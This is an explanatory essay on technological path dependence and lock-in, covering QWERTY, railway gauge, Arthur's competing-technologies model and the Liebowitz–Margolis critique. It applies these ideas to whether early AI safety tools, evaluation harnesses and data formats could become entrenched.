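# Technological lock-in and the durability of AI safety practices

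## What do path dependence and lock-in mean, and how could they apply to a safety practice?

A process is path dependent when its later outcomes depend on the order of earlier events. The Stanford economists Paul David and W. Brian Arthur developed the idea in the 1980s to explain how a technology can stay dominant long after the circumstances that favoured it have gone. Such a process can reach lock-in, a state in which every new adopter chooses the leading technology and small incentives no longer change this. In an ergodic process, by contrast, the long-run outcome does not depend on early chance events. If someone tosses a fair coin often enough, the share of heads settles near one half, whatever the first ten tosses were.

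Lock-in is relevant to AI safety because AI companies test their systems before release, screen their outputs and limit what they may do, and much of this work relies on software and shared file formats. An early tool or format might become entrenched, as a keyboard layout did. That could keep a good safety practice going after enthusiasm for it fades, or it could preserve the tool while the practice lapses. Writers on AI often use "lock-in" to mean the permanent fixing of a society's values, but here it refers only to technologies and practices.

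### The QWERTY keyboard

The standard example is the typewriter keyboard, whose history David (1985) tells in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*. Christopher Latham Sholes, a printer, applied for a patent on a writing machine in 1867. Its typebars, the metal arms with the letters on them, struck the paper from below, where the typist could not see the result. When she typed fast, the bars clashed and stuck, and each further keystroke printed the same letter again until she lifted the carriage to look. Sholes spent about six years rearranging the keys to reduce the clashes. In 1873 the arms maker E. Remington and Sons took over manufacturing, and its mechanics finished the layout. They moved the R into the top row, which let salesmen type the brand name, TYPE WRITER, using only that row.

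Some researchers dispute the jamming explanation. According to Smithsonian Magazine, they trace the layout to advice from telegraph operators, who used early machines to transcribe Morse code. David's argument holds either way, because it depends on what happened twenty years later and hardly at all on why Sholes chose the layout.

Early sales gave little sign that QWERTY would become the standard. The typewriter cost $125, the venture nearly went bankrupt in 1878, and David estimates that not much more than 5,000 QWERTY machines existed in the United States at the start of the 1880s. Rival makers had designs without typebars, so they could arrange the keys in any order. Hammond and Blickensderfer sold typewriters with an "Ideal" keyboard, whose home row, DHIATENSOR, could spell over 70 percent of English words. Yet by the mid-1890s the American industry was moving to QWERTY, and over the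 next ten years the main makers of machines without typebars began to offer it as an option. David dates the lock-in to that period, just when better engineering had removed any mechanical reason for the layout.

Touch typing had arrived in the meantime, late in the 1880s, and from the start its methods fitted the Remington keyboard. After that, the typewriter was one half of a system, and the other half was the typist's memory of where the keys were. Nobody had designed the system as a whole. David attributed lock-in to three of its features.

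One is technical interrelatedness, meaning that the parts of a system must fit one another. An office that bought a typewriter needed typists who knew its keyboard, and a typist needed offices that owned the kind of machine she had learned on. Interrelatedness explains the persistence of a standard better than the long life of equipment does. Douglas Puffert, an economic historian, points out that no gauge-specific railway equipment from the early nineteenth century remains in use, although the gauge (the width between the rails) has survived. Railways almost never replace all their track and wagons at once, so each replacement has to fit the equipment still in use.

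David's next condition is system-wide economies of scale. Typing on QWERTY became cheaper for each user as more people adopted it. Typists had slightly more reason to learn the layout each time an office bought a QWERTY machine, and offices had slightly more reason to buy one as more typists learned it.

The last is what David called the "quasi-irreversibility" of investment. A typist who had learned one layout could not sell that skill back or easily convert it to another. Economists use the term "switching cost" for what a user must spend or give up to move from one technology to another. In the 1890s, makers of rival machines could now change their keyboards cheaply, while typists could not easily change their habits, so the makers adopted the layout typists already knew. Employers had little reason to pay for retraining, since a retrained typist could take the skill to another firm. David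 remarks that the wartime US Navy, not an ordinary employer, tried retraining typists on the Dvorak Simplified Keyboard, a rival layout that August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey patented in 1932.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis later disputed that QWERTY was the worse layout, but according to Galbraith and Kay (2025) it is still widely used as the classic case of path dependence. The mechanism of the three conditions can operate even when the winner is not bad, as long as the winner's lead reinforces itself.

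### Where increasing returns come from

A technology has increasing returns to adoption when the payoff from choosing it rises with the number of others who have chosen it, so a lead reinforces itself. Many things work the other way. Hydroelectric power, for example, gets more expensive as a country uses more of it, because the good dam sites run out. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) contrasts this with an imaginary island where cars arrive all at once and there is no rule about which side of the road to use. Drivers at first choose more or less at random. Once one side gets far enough ahead by chance, everyone else adopts it, and a small payment to any single driver to switch would then achieve nothing. This is the simplest form of lock-in, and the side that wins need not be better.

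Drawing on Arthur's work, the political scientist Paul Pierson listed four sources of increasing returns in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000): large set-up costs, learning, coordination and expectations. Set-up costs are the simplest, since a factory that has paid for its machines makes each further unit more cheaply. Coordination covers two effects that will matter separately for AI tools: the direct benefit of using what others use, and the supply of products that go with it.

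Learning by use makes a technology better as people gain experience with it. The light-water reactor, the usual design for civilian nuclear reactors, came from submarine power plants. Governments hurried it into civilian use during the Cold War because a show of peaceful nuclear technology had political value. Engineers then gained their experience with that design, which made it the rational choice for the next reactor. Puffert takes this history from the economist Cowan, who argued that other designs might have been better with equal development. This claim is hard to check because the other designs never received equal development.

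Network effects are the benefits people get directly from others using the same thing, and railway gauge is the clearest example. The engineer George Stephenson had worked on coal tramways near Newcastle with rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart, and he used the same width for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830. Later railways wanted to run their trains onto neighbouring lines, so they nearly always copied their neighbours' gauge, even when their own engineers preferred another. More than half of the world's railway routes now use Stephenson's gauge. A competing team for the Liverpool contract had proposed 5 feet 6 inches, and Puffert thinks the history of gauge might have been very different if that team had won.

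Complementary products make a technology useful without being part of it. In the contest between the VHS and Betamax video recorders of the 1970s and 1980s, rental shops stocked more films for the system with more owners, and new buyers then chose the system with more films. Puffert reports that Cusumano and colleagues found VHS already had a strong lead when the rental market appeared, so film rentals can explain why Betamax disappeared but not why it fell behind.

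Earlier in the same contest, more and more suppliers and distributors backed VHS because they saw others backing it and expected it to become the standard. Such expectations help to fulfill themselves, and the winner need not have any other advantage. David suggested that expectations also magnified QWERTY's very small early lead.

*Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?* (David, 1994) extended the argument from machines to conventions, organisations and rules. Friends who must meet in town without having agreed on a place will go where they met last time, however they first chose it, because each expects the others to remember it. Large organisations depend on shared codes and routines in a similar way. David compared these to durable equipment because people have to learn them and a change to one part has to fit the rest. This is the main reason to think that path dependence could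 apply to a safety practice, which consists partly of software and partly of what people in an organisation are used to doing.

Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, nonetheless warned against equating increasing returns with path dependence, and showed that increasing returns are neither necessary nor sufficient for history to matter. Constraints can also make history matter. During the Second World War, American wage controls stopped firms from raising pay but left them free to improve benefits, so employers competed for workers by offering health insurance. The health system then developed around firms as customers, which left individual plans at a disadvantage. The wage controls started this path by ruling out higher pay, and the growing popularity of employer insurance was only part of what followed.

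### Safety tooling, evaluation harnesses and specification formats

Safety tooling is software that limits or watches what an AI system does while people are using it. A filter scans the text going into or out of an AI model and blocks certain material, such as instructions for making a weapon. A monitor follows the actions of an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, and raises an alarm or stops the agent when something looks wrong. A permission prompt halts the agent before a risky step, such as deleting files, until the user approves. These tools could improve with use, because each false alarm or missed attack gives their makers something to correct. It is less obvious that a company benefits directly when others use them too, since its permission prompt works just as well if no other company has one.

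An evaluation harness is software that gives test tasks to an AI model, scores the answers and keeps the logs. To test whether a new model will help with a cyberattack, for example, a laboratory might use a harness to give it a few hundred tasks, along with any tools the test allows, and count how many attempts succeed. The harness also sets details that affect the result, such as the wording of the questions and the number of tries. All of David's conditions could plausibly arise here. Test authors write tasks to fit a particular harness, staff learn its commands, and a laboratory that changes harness may be unable to compare new scores with old ones.

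A specification format is an agreed way of writing down information, such as test results or a tool's permissions, so that different organisations can read it. A format for test results might specify where the model's name goes, how to record a failed run and which settings the file must list. Of the three objects, this one most resembles railway gauge, because most of its value comes from other organisations being able to read the file.

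### A practice and its infrastructure

The practice is what people do for safety, such as testing a model before release. The infrastructure is the tool, format or rule through which they do it. The histories above are all about infrastructure, explaining which keyboard, gauge or video system prevailed among people who were going to type, run trains or watch films anyway. Arthur built this into his model by assuming that each adopter "cannot afford to be without working machinery" and so must pick one of the technologies on offer.

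A company can usually run an AI system without a filter. The system will still answer its users, perhaps a little faster. Increasing returns directly affect which filter the company chooses, but they could affect whether it filters at all only indirectly. For example, if a popular tool makes filtering cheap, the company gains less by dropping it. Interrelatedness can also protect a practice as well as a format. If a customer's software rejects any model that lacks a test report in the agreed format, a company that skips the test can't supply its model to that customer.

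In the 1980s the Apple IIc computer had a built-in switch that instantly changed its keyboard from QWERTY to Dvorak. David doubted that many owners would use it, because they would have to learn to type again. An AI agent's permission prompt is just as easy to turn off, but the user has nothing to relearn and avoids an interruption every time the agent would have asked. The switching cost that kept typists on QWERTY is therefore absent for the prompt, or even negative.

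A safety practice can also lose its effect while its infrastructure keeps running, without anyone deciding to end it. David cites the common explanation of the handshake, that an open hand once showed a stranger that it held no weapon. People kept the gesture after the reason for it had gone. Similarly, a harness might go on testing every new model and filing its report after the models have outgrown the tasks, or after managers have stopped acting on the scores. Political scientists use the term "drift" for cases where a rule or test stays formally the same while changed circumstances reduce its effect. Conversely, a laboratory may replace its harness with a better one and keep testing before every release, in which case the practice has lasted even though the old tool was never locked in.

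## How does lock-in arise in Arthur's model, and what is an early push worth?

An early tool can become entrenched only if later adopters respond to what earlier ones chose. Arthur built a small model of that response in 1983 and published it in the *Economic Journal* in 1989. According to Page's short introduction to a reprint, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*, the article has more than 13,000 citations and changed the usual economic claim that markets choose the best technology into one that holds only under certain conditions. The model uses the mathematics of a repeated coin toss, which makes it possible to calculate the value of an early push.

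### Two technologies and two kinds of adopter

In Arthur's model, a long line of adopters choose between two technologies, A and B, that do the same job. Each adopter chooses once, when its old equipment wears out, and keeps that technology from then on. Arthur calls the adopters "agents", which is the economist's term for anyone who makes a choice and doesn't refer to AI agents. They arrive in random order, and each is equally likely to be an R-agent, who naturally prefers A, or an S-agent, who naturally prefers B.

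An agent's payoff has a fixed part, for how well the technology suits that type, and a part that depends on how many others have already chosen it. If $n_A$ agents have chosen A and $n_B$ have chosen B, the payoffs are:

| | Technology A | Technology B |
|---|---|---|
| R-agent | $a_R + r\,n_A$ | $b_R + r\,n_B$ |
| S-agent | $a_S + s\,n_A$ | $b_S + s\,n_B$ |

The natural preferences mean $a_R$ is greater than $b_R$, and $b_S$ is greater than $a_S$. The numbers $r$ and $s$ measure how much each earlier adopter adds to the payoff, and both are positive under increasing returns. Each agent knows the current payoffs and chooses the technology with the higher one, without considering what later agents will do.

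An R-agent will abandon A once B has enough extra adopters to outweigh the natural preference, that is, when $b_R + r\,n_B$ exceeds $a_R + r\,n_A$. Rearranged, this happens when B's lead is greater than

$$L = \frac{a_R - b_R}{r}.$$

By the same steps, an S-agent switches to A when A's lead is greater than

$$U = \frac{b_S - a_S}{s}.$$

Between these two switching points, everyone follows their own taste. Each arrival is equally likely to be an R-agent, who raises A's lead by one, or an S-agent, who lowers it by one, so the lead follows a random walk. If A's lead passes U, S-agents start choosing A as well, and every later arrival makes the lead larger, so B can never recover. The same happens in reverse if B's lead passes L. Each switching point is therefore an "absorbing barrier", and the market is locked in once the lead crosses it. With an endless line of agents, the walk reaches one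 of the barriers with probability one, so the two technologies cannot share the market for ever.

The chance that A wins follows from the fairness of the coin. A fair game has an expected gain of zero, whenever the gambler stops. Here the game stops either with A ahead by U, which happens with some probability $p$, or with A behind by L. So $pU - (1-p)L = 0$, which gives

$$p = \frac{L}{L+U}.$$

If A already has a lead of $x$ when the line starts to move, A's chance is $(L+x)/(L+U)$. This chance grows with $L$, the lead that B needs. $L$ is large when R-agents strongly prefer A or care little about how many others have adopted each technology, and either makes them harder to win over to B.

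The model does not require real chance. Arthur imagines an observer who knows every payoff and preference but not when the agents' old equipment will fail. He calls whatever this observer does not know "historical small events". An observer who knew them all could predict which technology would win.

### Two imaginary harnesses

Suppose that A and B are two evaluation harnesses, and that each laboratory already using a harness adds 0.2 to its value for the next one, because of fixed bugs and shared tasks. With no other users, R-laboratories would get 4 units more from A than from B, and S-laboratories would get 6 units more from B. Then L is 4/0.2, or 20, and U is 6/0.2, or 30. To keep the arithmetic clean, let a laboratory that is exactly indifferent follow the leader, so that lock-in comes as soon as B is 20 ahead or A is 30 ahead. A's chance of winning is 20/50, or 0.4. (Breaking ties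 at random barely changes this.)

The order in which laboratories arrive can determine which harness gets locked in. Suppose there are thirty R-laboratories and thirty S-laboratories. If all the R-laboratories come first, A is 30 users ahead when the first S-laboratory arrives, and all sixty choose A. If all the S-laboratories come first, all sixty choose B. If the two types alternate, each harness ends up with thirty users and neither is locked in.

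B is the better harness for the group in this example, but A still wins four times in ten. If every laboratory adopts the same harness, the benefit from the number of users is the same for A and B. R-laboratories lose 4 units by using B and S-laboratories lose 6 by using A, so B is worth one unit more per laboratory on average.

Suppose a funder persuades five extra laboratories to adopt A before the others start choosing. A then begins with a lead of five, which raises its chance of lock-in from 0.4 to 25/50, or 0.5, a gain of two percentage points per extra laboratory. The funder could instead pay an S-laboratory that was about to choose B to choose A. At the start, this costs just over 6 units, the size of the laboratory's preference for B, and raises A's chance by four points, because A's lead goes up by one instead of down by one.

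Once A is 100 ahead, an R-laboratory gets 0.2 × (100 + 20), or 24 units more from A than from B, so only a subsidy above 24 will bring it to B. An S-laboratory, which would have chosen B in an empty market, needs more than 0.2 × (100 − 30), or 14. One such payment does little, since the next laboratory still faces a lead of 99. Bringing the lead down to 29, where S-laboratories start choosing B again without a subsidy, would mean paying 71 laboratories in a row, at a total cost of about 850 units on average. B would then have a 2 percent chance of winning, and one extra user at the outset would have raised its chance by the same two percentage points.

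### Constant and diminishing returns

With constant returns, $r$ and $s$ are zero. R-agents always take A and S-agents always take B, so there are no barriers and the lead drifts randomly. It can become large in absolute terms, but it grows more slowly than the market. After 10,000 adopters, a typical lead is about 100, which puts A's share about half a percentage point from one half.

With diminishing returns, as in hydroelectric power, $r$ and $s$ are negative. If A gets far enough ahead, even R-agents choose B. Beyond the switching points, both types choose whichever technology is behind, so the barriers reflect the walk back towards the middle instead of absorbing it as they do under increasing returns. The lead stays within fixed limits, and each technology's market share again settles at one half.

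Arthur compares the regimes on four properties. A process is efficient if, at every stage, no agent type would have done better with the options passed over than with those taken. It is flexible if a very small change in one technology's payoff, made at any stage, still affects some later choices. It is predictable if an observer can forecast market shares with an error that shrinks toward zero as the market grows. It is ergodic if different sequences of small events lead to the same long-run shares.

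| Returns | Efficient | Flexible | Predictable | Ergodic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Diminishing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Increasing | Not necessarily | No | No | No |

Lock-in can be inefficient even when chance plays no part. Suppose all agents are of one type. A is worth 10 to its first user and 0.1 more to each further one, while B starts at 8 and gains 0.5 with each user. The first agent chooses A, which makes A even better for the second, and so on. After fifty adopters A is worth 15, but B would have been worth 33 if they had all chosen it. The outcome is poor even though each agent chose sensibly and the observer could foresee the whole sequence. Chance matters only when agents differ, because the order in which they arrive then affects the outcome.

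For policy, the two regimes differ mostly in when a government needs to act. Under diminishing returns, it can wait for the better mix of technologies to emerge. Under increasing returns, the technology that survives may not be the best, and correcting the outcome later is awkward. Arthur gives the example of a government that tries to keep both road and rail healthy by subsidising whichever has fallen behind. A small subsidy does not revive the weaker one, while a large subsidy can shift the whole market to it and drive out the other.

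### What the model implies about early safety work

The counterfactual value of a piece of work is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. For early safety work, the size of this difference depends on whether the process is ergodic.

In an ergodic process, early work can change when events happen but not where they end. Page illustrates this with the settlement of the American West. Which regions gained people in 1852 depended on where people had moved in the previous three years and on the discovery of gold. But if expansion was going to happen anyway, people would eventually have moved from Ohio to California without the gold. Similarly, suppose every large AI company would test its models for some danger by 2030, and early work on a test harness makes this happen in 2028. The work gains two years of testing, which may matter a great deal if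 someone would have released a dangerous model in that time, but the state of affairs in 2035 is the same as it would have been.

In the constant-returns version of the harness example, seeding five users of A raises A's expected share only from 50 to 50.25 percent after another thousand laboratories have chosen. Under diminishing returns, later agents' choices cancel the effect of the push.

In a non-ergodic process, the same five users can change the end state. Their value is the change in probability (ten percentage points in the example) times the difference in value between a world that uses A and one that uses B, for as long as the lock-in lasts. This can be far larger than a gain of two years, but it can also be negative. By the laboratories' own payoffs, B was the better harness, so seeding A did harm on average. The push makes sense only if A has a benefit those payoffs leave out,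 such as catching dangers to the public, and that benefit is worth more than one unit per laboratory.

In the model, each seeded user adds the same two points at any moment before lock-in and none afterwards, so a funder who does not yet know which harness is better has reason to wait and learn. The risk is that lock-in happens in the meantime. With barriers at 20 and 30, lock-in takes 600 adoptions on average, and the chance that it comes within the first 100 is about one in twenty. With barriers at 2 and 3, it would take six adoptions on average, and a funder who waited would usually be too late.

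Arthur advises a government with a clear favourite to "tilt" the process at the outset, and adds that this works especially well if events are already close to locking in the preferred choice. The example supports his second point. When A is 28 ahead, an S-laboratory needs only a little over 0.4 units to choose A, compared with 6 at the start, and the payment still buys four percentage points.

Arthur was less confident that anyone would know which technology to favour. His agents take the best option at hand, so none of them has a reason to develop a promising technology that is still poor. One remedy is to let early explorers collect payment from later users, as a patent does. But latecomers can easily get around a narrow patent, and a broad one stops others from exploring. A government could pay for the exploration, but the eventual returns of an undeveloped technology are hard to find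 out. People who fund safety tools have the same problem, with the added difficulty that users' preferences are a poor guide to public safety.

Unlike Arthur's agents, a real laboratory can also choose neither harness. Suppose that A is 100 ahead with nobody using B, and that an R-laboratory gets 2 units more from testing with A than from not testing at all. Moving it to B still takes more than 24 units, but an inducement of just over 2, such as the chance to release a model a week earlier, would make it stop testing. Lock-in measures the leader's advantage over its rival, so a harness can be safe from other harnesses even when a small inducement could end testing itself.

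### How far the result depends on the assumptions

Arthur's model assumes two technologies and two types of agent. He shows that the same kind of result holds with more technologies, and expects it to hold if agents' tastes vary continuously. In that case the sharp barriers disappear, and more and more agents choose the leading technology against their own taste as its lead grows.

The even split between R-agents and S-agents matters a great deal for the value of an early push but little for whether lock-in occurs. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a web appendix that treats the model as a gambler's ruin problem, gives a formula for A's chance of winning when one type is more common. (For an even split, the formula printed there gives B's chance under A's name.) If 55 percent of the laboratories in the example are R-laboratories, A's chance is 98.2 percent,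 and five seeded users raise it to 99.3 percent. If only 45 percent are, the seeding raises it from 0.2 to 0.7 percent. The ten-point gain came from an evenly balanced contest. When most users lean one way, a handful of early adopters is very unlikely to decide the outcome, though the process is still non-ergodic.

Lock-in also requires a large enough market or barriers that are close enough together. Arthur assumes an endless line of agents, and he notes that with a finite number the walk may never reach a barrier. In the example, if only a hundred laboratories ever chose a harness, both harnesses would usually still be in use at the end.

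Technologies can share the market when returns level off, too. Suppose that the first fifteen users find all the bugs worth finding, so that further users add nothing. Other users then contribute at most 15 × 0.2, or 3 units, which is less than either type's natural preference. R-laboratories therefore stay with A and S-laboratories with B, however lopsided the market becomes. Returns are likely to level off for a tool that improves with others' use only because they expose its faults. This is less likely for a file format, where each new user is one more organisation to exchange files with. Strong differences in need also allow sharing. Arthur mentions two machines for spinning cotton, the ring and the mule, which shared the market up to the 1920s. The ring worked well with a narrow range of cotton grades, while the mule was less efficient but could handle more of them, and manufacturers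 had access to different cotton.

The agents in Arthur's basic model consider past adoptions but not future ones, whereas someone choosing a format cares about who will be using it in five years. Arthur thought that expectations about future adoption, which are partly self-fulfilling, would usually make the market even less stable. In the example, an S-laboratory that expects A to end up more than 30 ahead will choose A even if nobody has adopted it yet. A credible announcement by a few large organisations could then have the same effect as seeding many users. Foresight may also prevent a bad result, and Liebowitz and Margolis object on this basis that informed people would avoid a harmful lock-in.

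Arthur thought another process was more common in practice than his random walk. People adopt a technology because it suits the conditions of the time, and by the time conditions change, users and their other equipment have adjusted to it. His examples were the programming language FORTRAN and the American colour television system. The model can represent this as a run of R-agents followed only by S-agents. The early adopters make no mistake, but their number decides which technology wins. With thirty R-laboratories at the start, A keeps the market for good. With twenty-nine, the first S-laboratory chooses B, all the others do the same, and B wins.

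### Increasing returns without path dependence

Page used urns of coloured balls to show that increasing returns are neither necessary nor sufficient for history to matter. Each draw represents a choice, and the balls added after it change the odds of the next draw. A colour has increasing returns if drawing it raises the chance of drawing it again.

The standard case is the Polya process. An urn starts with one maroon and one brown ball, and each time a ball is drawn, it goes back with another of its colour. The proportion of maroon eventually settles, but it can settle anywhere, for example at 80 percent in one run and 37 percent in another. Here increasing returns do make the long run depend on history.

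Page then changes the rule. The urn starts with one maroon ball and two brown ones. Drawing maroon adds one ball of each colour, which raises the chance of drawing maroon again. If the first draw is maroon, that chance rises from 33 to 40 percent. Drawing brown adds a number of brown balls that increases with every period. Both colours have increasing returns, but brown's are so much stronger that its share approaches 100 percent in every run. Early luck affects only how quickly this happens.

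He also constructs the converse, in which history matters for the long run although no colour has increasing returns. There are four colours. Drawing red adds a maroon ball and drawing maroon adds a red one, and green and brown support each other in the same way. Each draw makes the colour just drawn slightly less likely to come up next, but it raises the combined share of that colour and its partner, exactly as in a Polya process. One could object that the increasing returns have only moved from single colours to pairs, but the example is still useful because it draws attention to products that support one another. For example, a harness might gain little from its own users and a good deal from a library of tasks that needs it.

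Page sets out the conditions under which the long-run distribution of outcomes depends on history. If a process has a finite number of possible states, fixed rules for moving between them and some route, however unlikely, from any state to any other, then it has only one long-run distribution. This theorem does not apply to Arthur's model, because there is no route back from beyond a barrier. Real software users can go back, because they can choose again. If a fixed number of laboratories reconsidered their harness every few years, and each had a small chance of going against the majority, the theorem would apply and no lead would be permanent. A lead might still last for decades, and Page points out that a process can take so long to reach its long-run distribution that knowing the distribution is of no use. For safety work, it is therefore more useful to ask how long an early advantage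 lasts than whether it is permanent.

Arthur and Page disagree about why petrol cars won. Around 1900, petrol, steam and electric cars competed, and all of them stood to improve with use. In Arthur's account, petrol gained its edge between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily better than the steam cars of the day. Larger makers such as Ransom Olds then switched to petrol, and steam could not catch up. Arthur cites a 1970 NASA study, which concluded that a steam car could weigh about the same as an ordinary one and cost no more in fuel. Page (2005), in *An Essay on The Existence and Causes of Path Dependence*, an earlier draft of the same argument, treats petrol as a case of increasing returns without path dependence. He writes that petrol had by far the largest returns and would win if history ran a million times.

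Neither proves his case. The NASA study suggests that developed steam cars could have been good, but it is no evidence that the contest was close in 1897. Page's stated reason, that nobody can carry electricity in a can, counts against electric cars but hardly against steam cars, which also burned liquid fuel. To settle the matter, one would have to know how fast steam cars would have improved with petrol's share of the buyers and engineers, and the historical record cannot show that. Anyone who claims that an early push decided the fate of a safety tool faces the same problem. It is fairly easy to show that the tool improved as more people used it, but harder to show that a rival with the same number of users would have come close to matching it.

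## Why did Liebowitz and Margolis doubt lock-in, and how strong is their case?

Arthur's model shows that a market can settle on the worse of two technologies. Liebowitz and Margolis (1995), in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, did not dispute the algebra, but they concluded that nobody had documented a convincing case of this happening when somebody knew of the better option and could have done something about it. They argued that anyone who sees a market heading for a costly mistake can make money by preventing it, and that Arthur's model leaves out most of the ways of doing so.

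### Three degrees of path dependence

Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three degrees of path dependence by the kind of mistake, if any, each involves. In first-degree path dependence, an early choice persists but does no harm. Someone who happens to part their hair on the left one morning may do so for life and lose nothing by it. In the second degree, people come to regret the outcome but could not have known better when they chose. In the third, the error was avoidable, because people knew of a better and feasible path and did not take it.

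The victory of VHS over Betamax video recorders could be an example of any of the three degrees, depending on what one assumes about the machines. If they were equally good, the outcome was arbitrary but harmless, which is first-degree. If Betamax later turned out to be much better, but nobody could tell while VHS was taking over, it would be second-degree. It would be third-degree if most buyers had preferred Betamax at the time but chose VHS, each unaware that the others shared the preference. It would also be third-degree if everyone today knew that switching to Betamax was worthwhile but stayed with VHS because everybody else had it. Liebowitz and Margolis use these stories only to illustrate the definitions, since they think VHS was in fact at least as good as Betamax.

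Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish third-degree path dependence from the milder grades by whether the outcome is remediable, a term they take from the economist Oliver Williamson. A poor outcome is remediable if a known and feasible arrangement could improve it at a gain larger than its cost, including the cost of organising the change. This shifts the burden of proof to anyone who says that a market has failed, who must name an arrangement that would have done better, not just imagine a world in which everyone had chosen differently.

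The test can become circular, though, because if every obstacle to a switch counts as a cost, whatever persists will look efficient. If the only obstacle is the expense of finding out what millions of video owners plan to do, Liebowitz and Margolis count that expense like any other and conclude that the switch isn't worth making. They say they don't believe the world is always optimal, but their test is informative only where someone can estimate the cost of organising a change without inferring it from the fact that nobody has made the change.

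### What the adopters know

Liebowitz and Margolis base their argument on a simple example from Arthur's 1989 article, in which all adopters have the same tastes. Puffert reprints the payoffs:

| Previous adopters | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology A | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 |
| Technology B | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 | 22 | 25 | 28 | 31 |

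The first adopter chooses A and all the others follow, although the two are level at thirty adopters and B pays more after that.

On one of two possible readings of the table, each adopter's payoff depends on how many people eventually choose the same technology, as with a telephone network. Someone who ends up with ninety fellow users then gets 19 from A or 31 from B. Adopters who know the table, and know that many more than thirty people will adopt, can all see that B is the better choice. Liebowitz and Margolis point out that everyone choosing B is then a Nash equilibrium, meaning nobody gains by switching alone.

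This part of their case is weaker than it looks, because choosing A is also a Nash equilibrium. Someone who takes B while ninety others take A gets 4 instead of 19. Each adopter must therefore know the table and also expect the others to act on it. Shalizi (1995) makes the same point about keyboards in *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence*. A firm that switches alone pays for the change and loses the benefit of using the same keyboard as everyone else, even if all firms would gain by switching together.

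Arthur told Liebowitz and Margolis that he meant the numbers in another way. Each adopter's payoff depends only on how many came before, and early adopters never get the higher payoffs that later ones enjoy. If each step in the table lasts for ten adopters, the first hundred get a total of 1,450 from A or 1,750 from B. The totals are equal, at 910, after seventy adopters, so B is better for the group as a whole only when more than seventy will adopt. (Liebowitz and Margolis print 2,090 as the total for B and put the turning point at fifty adopters, but neither figure follows from the table.)

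Liebowitz and Margolis ask why anyone who knew the table would adopt early, when waiting pays more. Arthur ruled out waiting by assuming that adopters need new equipment as soon as the old breaks down. If they consider only their own payoff at the time, they will choose A, whatever they know about the future.

The mistake is remediable only if somebody knows that B would be better in the long run. If nobody does, the choice of A is at most second-degree path dependence, and Liebowitz and Margolis doubt that B has even been discovered in any meaningful sense. Anyone who does know could profit by bringing the adopters together or by selling them the information. So third-degree lock-in requires someone who knows enough to correct the error but doesn't use that knowledge, and adopters who know hardly anything beyond the next payoff. Liebowitz and Margolis call these conditions very restrictive.

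These conditions are restrictive, but most defenders of path dependence never claimed they were common. Puffert says that the well-known cases typically involve imperfect foresight, which is normal for a new product in an untested market. He adds that Kenneth Arrow, in the foreword to Arthur's collected papers, limited the model to cases where people form their expectations from little information. On this point, the critique mostly shows that path dependence causes harm when people are ignorant of the better choice, and that nobody can correct an error until someone notices it.

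### How ownership pays the first adopters

Someone who knows that B is better can act on that knowledge most easily by owning B. Liebowitz and Margolis explain the idea with land. A new business district becomes more productive as more firms move there, so every firm would like to arrive last. Someone who owns all the land can charge the first firms a low rent, or even pay them to come, and recover the money from later arrivals.

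The same can be done with the table. Suppose that B has an owner, A is free to everyone, and a hundred adopters arrive one by one. The first ten would get 10 from A and 4 from B, so the owner has to pay each of them 6 (strictly, slightly more). Each of the next ten needs 3, and the ten after that need nothing, because B is now worth 10 as well. By then the owner has spent 90. Nobody has adopted A, so it still offers newcomers only 10, and the owner can charge later adopters the difference between B's value and A's. That is 3 each for the next ten, 6 each for the ten after them, and so on up to 21 each for the last ten. The charges come to 840, which leaves a profit of 750.

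If A also has an owner, the two owners can bid against each other for early adopters. With a hundred adopters to come, A's owner can offer at most 1,450 in total, which is all the value A creates, and B's owner can match this and keep 300. With only fifty to come, A creates 600 and B creates 500, so A's owner wins, and A is then the better choice. Liebowitz and Margolis add that when B creates more value, its owner can fail to collect some of it from later users and still win.

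This works only if someone can charge the later adopters. Arthur assumed that both technologies were open to all, so he excluded patented techniques and trade secrets from his model. Railway gauge fits his assumption well, because nobody owned the distance between two rails. Nobody could pay an early railway to build to a better gauge and then collect from the lines that copied it. Puffert counts the history of gauge as a case where Arthur's model applies, because the technique had no owner and the builders had limited foresight.

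A free software tool is in much the same position. If the thirty-first user of B can download it at no charge, whoever spent 90 on the first twenty cannot get the money back. A company that sells services around the tool could still subsidize the early users, as could a government or charity that cares about later users and doesn't need repayment. But then the better tool gets started only if such a sponsor exists and correctly judges which tool is better. Liebowitz and Margolis mention patents, copyright and control of critical inputs as ways of owning a technology, and developers of free and open tools deliberately give up most of these.

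### Laboratory tests of platform choice

Theory allows people to settle on either technology, so it makes sense to test which one they choose. Klein (2009), in *More Evidence Against the QWERTY Effect*, quotes the economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan on the advantages of laboratory experiments over historical cases. The experimenter knows for certain which technology is worse, decides how large a head start it gets, and can repeat the contest.

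In *The Quest for QWERTY*, Hossain and Morgan (2009) put participants into markets of four, with two people of each type, like two buyers and two sellers. In each period, everyone simultaneously chose platform A or B. Participants earned more when more people of the opposite type chose the same platform, and less when the other person of their own type did. In one version, A charged an access fee of 2 and B a fee of 5. After fees, each participant got 9 points if all four chose A and 7 if all four chose B, while anyone who chose differently from the other three got 1. Both outcomes were therefore Nash equilibria, but everyone earned more on A. Each contest lasted fifteen periods, and only one platform was open for the first five, which could give the worse one a head start.

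Hossain and Morgan pooled four sessions containing sixty such contests. All sixty markets tipped to a single platform, and the worse platform never won, even when it had started with a monopoly. HKUST (2010), Hossain's university at the time, summarised the result as showing that the market always goes to the superior platform.

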